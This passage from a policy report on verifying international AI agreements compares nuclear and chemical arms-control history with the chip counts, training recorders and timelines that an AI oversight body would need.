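Baker finds that all the strongest systems of nuclear verification grew out of weaker ones. The first American–Soviet arms treaties, in 1972, relied on satellites and other national intelligence, because the Soviet Union rejected inspections as a cover for spying. The INF Treaty introduced inspections for medium-range missiles, and START extended them to the more important long-range ones. Early test bans relied on each state's own sensors, and the international monitoring network came later.

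The IAEA took the longest. The first facility under its safeguards was a Japanese research reactor in 1959, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The agency's first inspection, in 1962, checked the design of a small reactor in Norway. Its first safeguards rules covered only reactors, and the United States offered four of its own for inspection. By 1968 the rules covered almost every type of nuclear plant. The agency carried out more than 2,000 inspections in 1986, according to Grumm's *IAEA safeguards*.

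Familiarity with inspections made the later steps possible. According to an IAEA history quoted by Baker, states would once have regarded short-notice inspections as "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty". After inspectors had visited reactors for some years without stealing secrets, governments found it easier to let them into more sensitive plants.

However, Baker started with strong systems and looked back at how they began, so the pattern doesn't show that weak systems usually become strong. The Biological Weapons Convention also began without inspections, and more than 50 years later it still has none. Some systems became weaker. A 2002 treaty between the United States and Russia had no verification of its own, although the earlier START treaty had an extensive system. New START dropped the round-the-clock monitoring of missile plants that START had used, reportedly because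 it was expensive and not very useful.

#### Iraq before 1991

Under the system that the IAEA's board approved for the NPT in 1971, inspectors checked nuclear material at the plants a state had declared, but had very little power to look for secret ones. Iraq, which had ratified the NPT in 1969, ran a secret weapons programme for years, partly in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting. Outsiders discovered how far the programme had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

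The negotiators had reasons for leaving the gap. Baker lists four that experts have suggested:

- Intelligence agencies would find secret plants and report them.
- Most states would find it too difficult to build a complete set of nuclear plants on their own.
- Governments would never accept inspectors with a right to look anywhere.
- The IAEA had no good way of finding secret plants.

The first assumption was wrong about Iraq, and the others became less true over the next 20 years. Proposals for chip treaties rely on similar assumptions, especially that intelligence agencies will find hidden data centres and that secret fabs are too difficult to build. These may be reasonable today but could fail in the same way.

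After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, people asked whether the IAEA would have detected military use of it in time, as *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997) recounts. Some former inspectors joined the debate publicly. Despite this warning, governments made no fundamental change to the safeguards system for another ten years.

After 1991, the IAEA could make some reforms faster than others. It found that it already had some powers it had never used, such as taking environmental samples that can reveal traces of nuclear work, and it could start using them without a new treaty. The wider access in the Additional Protocol needed a new agreement, which took until 1997, and then each state had to adopt it. Baker reports that 132 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force for 2021. For 60 of them, the IAEA was still evaluating whether there was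 any undeclared nuclear activity.

The old system caught some violations. When inspectors first checked North Korea's declaration, they found that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted. But by Baker's count, the system missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. The improved system has no known major failure, although very few states have tested it.

Nuclear verification could survive a weak start partly because bombs take so long to build in secret. Iraq had worked on its programme for about a decade and still had no weapon. A chip verification body would have far less time to learn from its mistakes. In the earlier staffing example, a forbidden training run could be finished on 1,000 missing chips in six days.

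The Iraq case also supports the earlier point that a new body can add inspectors later more easily than it can add legal powers, since states took six years just to agree on the IAEA's extra access.

### The bodies that nobody created

A table of verification bodies leaves out most of the negotiations that failed. In 1946 Bernard Baruch presented a US plan for an international authority to control atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. *The origin of international safeguards* traces the route from that plan to the IAEA, which began more than a decade later with far weaker powers.

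The Biological Weapons Convention came closer to getting an inspectorate. States began negotiating a protocol with inspections in 1995. By 2000 the talks seemed advanced enough for Feakes and Kenyon to write their study of the OPCW's unresolved issues as guidance for a planned Organization for the Prohibition of Biological Weapons. An earlier paper in the same series had included a draft resolution to create the organization's preparatory commission. The negotiations collapsed after the United States rejected the protocol in July 2001, partly because it doubted that inspections would catch cheating and feared that they would expose its companies' secrets.

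A third failure is especially relevant to chips because it concerns production. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed to negotiate a ban on making nuclear material for weapons, but decades of effort have produced no treaty. The ban would have required inspectors to check enrichment and reprocessing plants in the nuclear powers themselves.

Counting these failures changes the average a lot. In the eight cases in the table that reached a first inspection, the median time from the start of talks was about four years. Adding four attempts that never reached one (the test-ban treaty, the biological protocol, the Baruch plan and the ban on nuclear material) would raise the median to seven or eight years. With nine failures instead of four, the median outcome would be no inspection. Nobody has a complete list of attempts, and it isn't clear which half-serious proposals should count.

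The surviving cases also involved rules that were relatively easy to check. The INF Treaty, for example, banned a whole class of missiles, so a single missile in the wrong place was a violation. Governments tend to sign agreements they think they can verify, so the table probably makes verification look quicker than it would be for a harder problem. The table's ten rows also provide less evidence than ten independent cases would, because the IAEA did some or all of the inspecting in five of them.

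### The closest matches for chips

No single case matches chip verification well, because its parts resemble different treaties.

Counting chips at factories looks most like a mixture of the INF Treaty and the OPCW. Perhaps 15 plants would need watching, compared with the thousands of chemical sites that states declared. A small team of guards could live beside each plant, as at Votkinsk, and could probably arrive within months of a treaty's entry into force. But unlike the missile plants, which made weapons for governments, chip factories make a commercial product for customers around the world. Their owners' worries about yield and process secrets are closer to those of chemical companies, so the OPCW's slow start with industry is the better guide to how access would go.

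The chip register resembles the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material, and the agency's history shows one way to ease commercial fears. Countries without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear powers offered to open their civilian plants to inspectors. According to Baker, this offer was reportedly critical in winning acceptance. The United States could similarly open a few large data centres before asking other countries to open theirs.

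The best comparisons for training recorders are with equipment that the host had to accept. CargoScan arrived late at Votkinsk, and the OPCW's blinded instrument took years to reach an industrial site. The CTBTO's network is a more hopeful precedent because engineers could build it before the treaty was in force. However, its stations detect explosions from far away and reveal little about their hosts, while a recorder would sit next to a company's most valuable model.

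If a state admitted inspectors after years of making its own chips, their task would be more like the one in Iraq in 1991. Inspectors there had to reconstruct past production from damaged sites, incomplete documents and interviews with officials who had reasons to lie. This took years, even though the inspectors had sweeping powers. The work would be easier with a willing government, but a nuclear power would not be under ceasefire terms requiring it to cooperate, as Iraq was.

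Small training runs most resemble biological weapons, which a state can make with ordinary laboratory equipment in an ordinary building. The Soviet Union kept a huge biological weapons programme after it joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, and Russia admitted this only in 1992. If it becomes possible to train dangerous models on only a few hundred chips, that convention will become a better guide than the nuclear treaties.

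## Estimating the time to the first enforceable finding

Past treaties show how long governments take to agree on rules and send inspectors. They are a poorer guide to how long engineers would need to build a training recorder, so an estimate for AI chips has to combine the diplomatic and engineering timelines. It also has to specify what the inspectors would have achieved by the end, because the time needed ranges from a few months to ten years or more depending on that goal.

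### Three finishing lines

The first inspection happens when inspectors with a legal right of entry walk into a declared fab or data centre and count chips. This requires an agreement and a trained team, but almost no new technology.

A credible worldwide chip count takes longer. The register would have to list nearly all of the world's AI computing power (95 percent is a reasonable standard), and random checks would have to agree with it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents of late 2025 would become about 50 million by the end of 2026. A 95 percent count would miss 2.5 million of them, which together could perform 10^24 operations in about seven minutes. Such a count would be good enough to plan inspections and penalise owners who hid chips, but not to show that nobody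 was training a forbidden model.

The last line is an enforceable finding about a training run. The oversight body would have to prove that a particular run broke the rules, using evidence that other states accept as grounds for penalties. Nobody can forecast the date of the first such finding, because it depends on when somebody cheats, but it is possible to estimate when the body would be able to prove a violation if one occurred.

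### Estimates that time different things

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, November 2024) gives some of the shortest estimates. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately. A secure processor added beside existing chips would take one to two years to develop and about another year to manufacture and install. New chips with strong built-in security would take at least two years to develop, then more than a year to become a large share of the chips in use. These estimates assume political will "similar to the U.S. response to 9/11, but globally".

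In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build. This need not conflict with Scher and Thiergart's estimate, because the two cover different periods. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments have already decided to act, and estimate how long a device would take. Belfield estimates how long it would take to get a set of working agencies, starting from ordinary politics, in which each step needs fresh consent.

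Two later studies give longer estimates for the hardware. Ansari reported in April 2026 that on-chip mechanisms would need 18 months to four years of development, then another four years to spread widely enough. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the MIRI draft, expect two to five years of development for mechanisms that a capable state couldn't secretly defeat, though weaker versions might be ready in months. They think engineers could then retrofit old chips in one to two years if someone was already tracking those chips.

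Both studies take their development times from *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, so neither confirms the other. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress in the year or more since that report appeared, so they counted the full two to five years again from 2025.

| Source | Milestone | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | First inspections | At once |
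| Scher and Thiergart | Register of chips | Under 1 year |
| Scher and Thiergart | Add-on processors fitted to existing chips | 2 to 3 years |
| Scher and Thiergart | Secure new chips a large share of the stock | Over 3 years |
| Scher and colleagues | Secure on-chip monitoring, retrofitted | 3 to 7 years |
| Harack and colleagues | Rules on data-centre computations verifiable | 5 years, perhaps less |
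| Ansari | On-chip mechanisms widely deployed | 5.5 to 8 years |
| Belfield | International institutions | Years or decades |

None of these estimates covers the whole path to an enforceable finding. The hardware estimates leave out the negotiations, and they allow little time for a rival state to examine the device and accept it.

### Most chips quickly, the rest slowly

The first part of a worldwide count could be quick because a few companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Outsiders can also already find many of the data centers. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. An earlier version, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, had located only 15 percent of the chips.

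The MIRI draft's schedule starts with the largest sites. Authorities would monitor clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest, down to clusters of just over 16, would take two years. But the treaty text in the same document gives states only 120 days to find, list and move every cluster above 16. The two-year figure is more believable, given how many governments missed the deadline for declaring chemical plants.

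The last few percent would include the chips that owners most want to hide. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even a million is only about 2 percent of 50 million, so a count could reach 95 percent without including any of them.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the regime tracks every new chip into a monitored building, no more can disappear. Inspectors would then have to search for old hidden chips only once. This is a good reason to start monitoring factories before the count is finished, since every month of untracked production adds to the chips inspectors may have to search for.

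### The tasks in order

Lawyers and inspectors can work on the steps from the agreement to the chip count while engineers work on those from the recorder's standard to its installation. However, engineers can retrofit old chips only after somebody has located them, and a recorder's log is of little use in a case until the agreement gives inspectors a right to read it.

The dates in this dependency chart are guesses, based on the published estimates and on how long earlier treaties and certification programmes took. They are counted from the political decision to create the regime.

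| Task | What has to come first | Emergency deal | Ordinary treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on a text and bring it into force | Political decision | Months 0–3 | Years 0–5 |
| Train inspectors | Money and a provisional staff | Months 0–3 | Years 4–5 |
| Make the first inspection | Entry into force, trained inspectors | Month 4 | Just after year 5 |
| Count the world's chips | Right of entry, sales records | Months 3–18 | Years 5–7 |
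| Write the recorder standard | Engineers from both sides | Months 0–3 | Years 3–4 |
| Design and build a recorder | Standard | Months 3–18 | Years 4–6 |
| Attack and certify it | Working prototype | Months 18–27 | Years 6–7.5 |
| Make and install recorders | Nearly approved design, located chips | Months 24–36 | Years 7.5–9.5 |
| Prove a first case | Installed recorders, chip count | Months 36–39 | Years 9.5–10 |

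#### Scenario 1: an emergency deal between two powers

Suppose an AI disaster frightens the United States and China into an agreement. Baker and colleagues cite the responses to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that such threats can bring rivals together fairly quickly. The leaders sign a short text after three months and apply it at once, without waiting for ratification. Each side borrows inspectors from its own agencies, and the first visit takes place in month 4.

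The worldwide count takes until month 18, because the two powers have to persuade or pressure everyone else to open their data centres. Meanwhile, engineers develop an add-on recorder, so nobody has to wait for new AI chips. Factories start making the recorder three months before testing ends, even though they may have to scrap some units.

The tasks would take 60 months if done one after another: 3 for the text, 15 for the count, 3 for the standard, 15 for the design, 9 for testing, 12 for production and installation, and 3 for the first case. Overlapping them cuts the total to 39 months.

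The design time is the least reliable estimate in the total. If design took four years, the top of Ansari's range, instead of 15 months, the total would rise to six years. Reaching agreement a month sooner would bring forward the first inspection but not the first training-run case, because the engineers would still be working on the design.

#### Scenario 2: an ordinary treaty

Suppose that, without a crisis, negotiations take three years and ratification another two. That is faster than the Chemical Weapons Convention, though the INF Treaty was ratified more quickly after signing. Inspectors would arrive soon after year 5, and the count would take two more years.

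Companies and governments put off serious spending on recorders until the treaty is signed in year 3, because they don't know what it will require. After that, the standard takes one year, the design two years, certification one and a half years, installation two years and the first case half a year. These steps add up to seven years, so the oversight body can first prove that a forbidden training run took place in year 10.

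This schedule assumes that the talks succeed. Many arms-control negotiations never led to an inspection, so ten years is a forecast for a treaty that works. The average over all attempts would be longer.

#### Scenario 3: gradual growth from export controls

In the third scenario, nobody decides to create a worldwide regime. The United States starts checking the location of exported chips after a year and adds stronger location mechanisms by year 4, roughly as the March version of the Chip Security Act would allow. Avellar sees export enforcement as a chance to test methods that are useful immediately and that a later AI agreement could also use.

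Belfield's plan for a chip agreement has similar steps. Members would begin with unique identifiers and a register, then add chain of custody and random audits, then on-chip features. If the allied exporters need two years after year 4 to agree on shared inspections, inspectors from an allied body would make their first visit in year 6.

Engineers start turning the location hardware into a training recorder in year 4, finish the design in year 6 and have it certified by the middle of year 8. After two more years of sales, most allied computing power has recorders, and the body could prove a case around year 10, but only against a company in a member country. A worldwide count would need China's participation. If China joined at the end of year 8, the count might be ready at the end of year 10. If China stayed out, the body would never inspect its chips or training runs.

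| Finishing line | Emergency deal | Ordinary treaty | Gradual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First inspection | 4 months | 5 years | 6 years, among allies |
| Credible worldwide count | 18 months | 7 years | 10 years, if China joins |
| Ability to prove a forbidden training run | 3¼ years | 10 years | 10 years, among allies |

### How fast recorders would spread

The emergency deal relies on retrofitting recorders to existing chips. If recorders came only with new chips, the oversight body would have to wait until new chips provided more computing power than old ones.

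Let *C* be the world's AI computing capacity on the day when every new chip starts to carry a recorder, and let capacity grow *k*-fold each year. After *t* years, total capacity is *C* × *k*^*t*. If no old chips retire, they still provide *C*, which is a share of *k*^(−*t*). The share with recorders is therefore:

1 − *k*^(−*t*)

| Yearly growth, *k* | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
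|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (capped production) | 17% | 31% | 42% |
| 2.3 | 57% | 81% | 92% |
| 2.6 (latest measurement) | 62% | 85% | 94% |
| 3.0 (growth in 2025) | 67% | 89% | 96% |

Growth seems to be slowing a little. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, compared with the latest figure of 2.6-fold growth. It also finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It sees some signs of further slowing, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

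The formula may also explain part of the gap between the published estimates. Scher and Thiergart allow a little over a year for secure chips to spread, while Ansari allows four. At 2.6-fold growth, the formula gives 62 percent after one year and 98 percent after four, so the two estimates could be for different points on the same curve.

A cap on chip production, which the MIRI draft allows, would make the wait much longer. With no expansion, recorders would spread only as old chips wore out and were replaced, which takes three to six years. Exemptions would also limit coverage, because if a tenth of new computing power came without recorders, the share with them could never pass 90 percent.

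Scher and colleagues object to relying on shares at all, because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips. If growth continued at 2.6-fold a year and recorders became standard at the end of 2028, about 340 million H100-equivalents would lack them. Three years later these would be only 6 percent of the total, but there would still be 340 million of them unless some had been retired. Waiting for new chips to outnumber the old ones is therefore no substitute for finding the old ones and retrofitting, guarding or switching them off.

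### Whether enforcement can begin with inspections alone

An international body could penalize a state for hiding chips or refusing access before recorders are available. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by what they require. Some, such as satellite images and customs records, require nothing from the suspected state. Others require its permission to enter, and the rest require special hardware. The methods could be ready in roughly that order, so the first penalties could come within months of the first inspection.

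The MIRI draft's rule that unverifiable chips must be switched off extends this to training. Refusing to switch the chips off becomes the violation, so inspectors don't have to prove what the chips were computing. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat shutdown as the reliable last resort, since the operator of a monitored building can cut the power to all its chips from one point.

The objection to the rule is that applying it strictly would mean switching off many chips used only to answer customers' questions. Until recorders are ready, the technical body could vouch for few large data centres unless it had permanent inspectors there. Governments would face strong pressure to relax the rule.

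Scher and Thiergart describe a restriction that would be easier to implement. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text to and from customers but not the much larger flow of data that groups need to train one model together. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code, although inspectors would have to watch the cables.

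Whether the restriction works depends on the limit it has to enforce. At 10^15 operations per second each, 128 chips would need almost 25 years to reach 10^26 operations, so the restriction would enforce a limit of that size well. They would need only 90 days to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24. To enforce that limit, the groups would have to be much smaller, or inspectors would have to interrupt them regularly.

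A whistleblower could also expose a forbidden training run in the first month, years before recorders could, but no government could count on this when deciding whether to sign.

### Preparing before an agreement

Most of the engineering can be done without a treaty. If a certifiable design already existed when the emergency deal began, testing could start on the first day, and the first case would be possible in month 21 instead of month 39. Under the ordinary treaty, starting the engineering when the talks start would move the first case from year 10 to about year 7.5. The remaining delay would come from the chip count, so more engineering wouldn't shorten it.

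The MIRI draft's schedule depends on months or years of such preparation before day 1. Authorities could monitor the largest clusters on day 1 only because they would already be tracking every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents. Before the treaty takes effect, they would also train staff and prepare buildings to receive chips from small sites. AI companies could install cameras and bandwidth limiters themselves, so inspectors would only have to check them.

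Scher and Thiergart list projects that need an early start, including secure add-on processors, data centres that rivals both trust, and tracking of existing chips and the supply chain. Baker and colleagues add pilot programmes with companies, and contests in which experts try to defeat the equipment. They say such efforts will determine whether governments have tested technologies to choose from, or only a few immature ones, when they want an agreement.

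Preparation might stall for good reasons. Nobody knows what a future treaty will require, so a government could pay for a recorder that measures the wrong thing. China might reject a finished American design, however good, because Chinese engineers had no part in it. Joint work on the standard would reduce both risks, but it needs some of the political trust that is missing.

Advance notice also helps states cheat. A state that expects inspectors in three years can buy chips through front companies while nobody is counting. Scher and colleagues raise the same worry about bringing sites under monitoring in stages. The international body should therefore start with sales records and factory counts, because these also cover the years before inspectors arrive.

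Scher and colleagues also describe a slower diplomatic route, as a possibility and not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations and research on verification. They would then exchange confidential lists of data centres and notify each other of large training runs. Later, they would test their inspection methods together before signing anything binding. This could shorten the wait after signature, but the total time would include the years spent on the earlier stages.

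### Whether AI-assisted engineering shortens the path

AI already does a lot of programming at the companies that build it. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. This measures usage, not how much faster the researchers finish their projects, but it makes a 2024 estimate of engineering time look too cautious.

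Several of the unsolved problems Baker and colleagues list are software problems, such as analysing the traffic between chips, predicting a workload's power use, and spotting code written to fool a rerun. AI could speed up this work a lot. It could also review circuit designs and mount attacks on prototypes.

The effect on the whole schedule is smaller. If AI halved the time for both design and testing, the emergency deal would reach its first case in month 27 instead of month 39. Even if design took no time, the first case would not come until month 24, because factories need months to make the chips and technicians have to visit data centres to install them.

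Better AI may not make states trust the recorders any sooner either. American officials would not accept a Chinese AI model's assurance that a Chinese recorder was sound, and the reverse is also true. A mathematical proof that the firmware met the standard would help, because each side could check it with its own software, but it would not show whether somebody had opened the case in a warehouse. Better AI would also help a state look for ways around the recorder, so the testers would have to find those weaknesses first.

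### Whether AI progress outruns verification

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development during which two powers keep adding compute. In the main example, the weaker power is six months behind. If it secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After two years of the pause, it would need only 5.7 months because it would have far more compute.

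The other side therefore has less and less time to notice and respond, and deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring cost after 18.9 months. Halving that cost extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start. More equal rivals have less time. If the weaker rival had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

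If the emergency deal included a pause from month 3, recorders could first support a case 36 months into the pause, after both of those limits had passed. With a design prepared in advance, they could do so after 18 months, just within the shorter limit, though that closeness is a coincidence because both numbers depend on guesses. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months, but growth of 2.6 times a year means doubling about every nine months, so the real limits would probably be longer. A production cap would extend them further.

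Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test case, leaves more time. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 and resume in 2040. The six years between the agreement and the pause would be enough for the emergency schedule, even with a four-year design phase, but not for an ordinary treaty if negotiations began in 2029.

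Better algorithms could also make a limit on training computation obsolete. If the computation needed for a dangerous model kept falling threefold a year, a model that took 10^24 operations when the ordinary treaty was signed would take about 5 × 10^20 seven years later, when inspectors could first prove a case. Sixteen H100s, which the MIRI draft would let anyone keep without monitoring, could do that in about eight hours. During the emergency deal's 39 months, the requirement would fall only to about 3 × 10^22 operations, which would take the same 16 chips roughly 20 days. The trend may not last, but a limit that nobody could lower for ten years would probably be useless by the end of that period.

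Ansari sees a similar problem with hardware. Recorders are easiest to require while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and that period may last only about as long as the recorders take to develop and deploy. If new manufacturers started making advanced chips before the recorders were deployed, the oversight body would need more agreements and more factory monitors before it could say that all new chips had recorders.

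As progress continued, the search for hidden chips would probably fail first. Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring of known chips to last longer, because each chip has its own checks however small the forbidden run is. But these checks would cost more as more owners became able to break the rule. An oversight body that started late might therefore still be able to enforce a rule on registered chips but know little about what was happening on the others.
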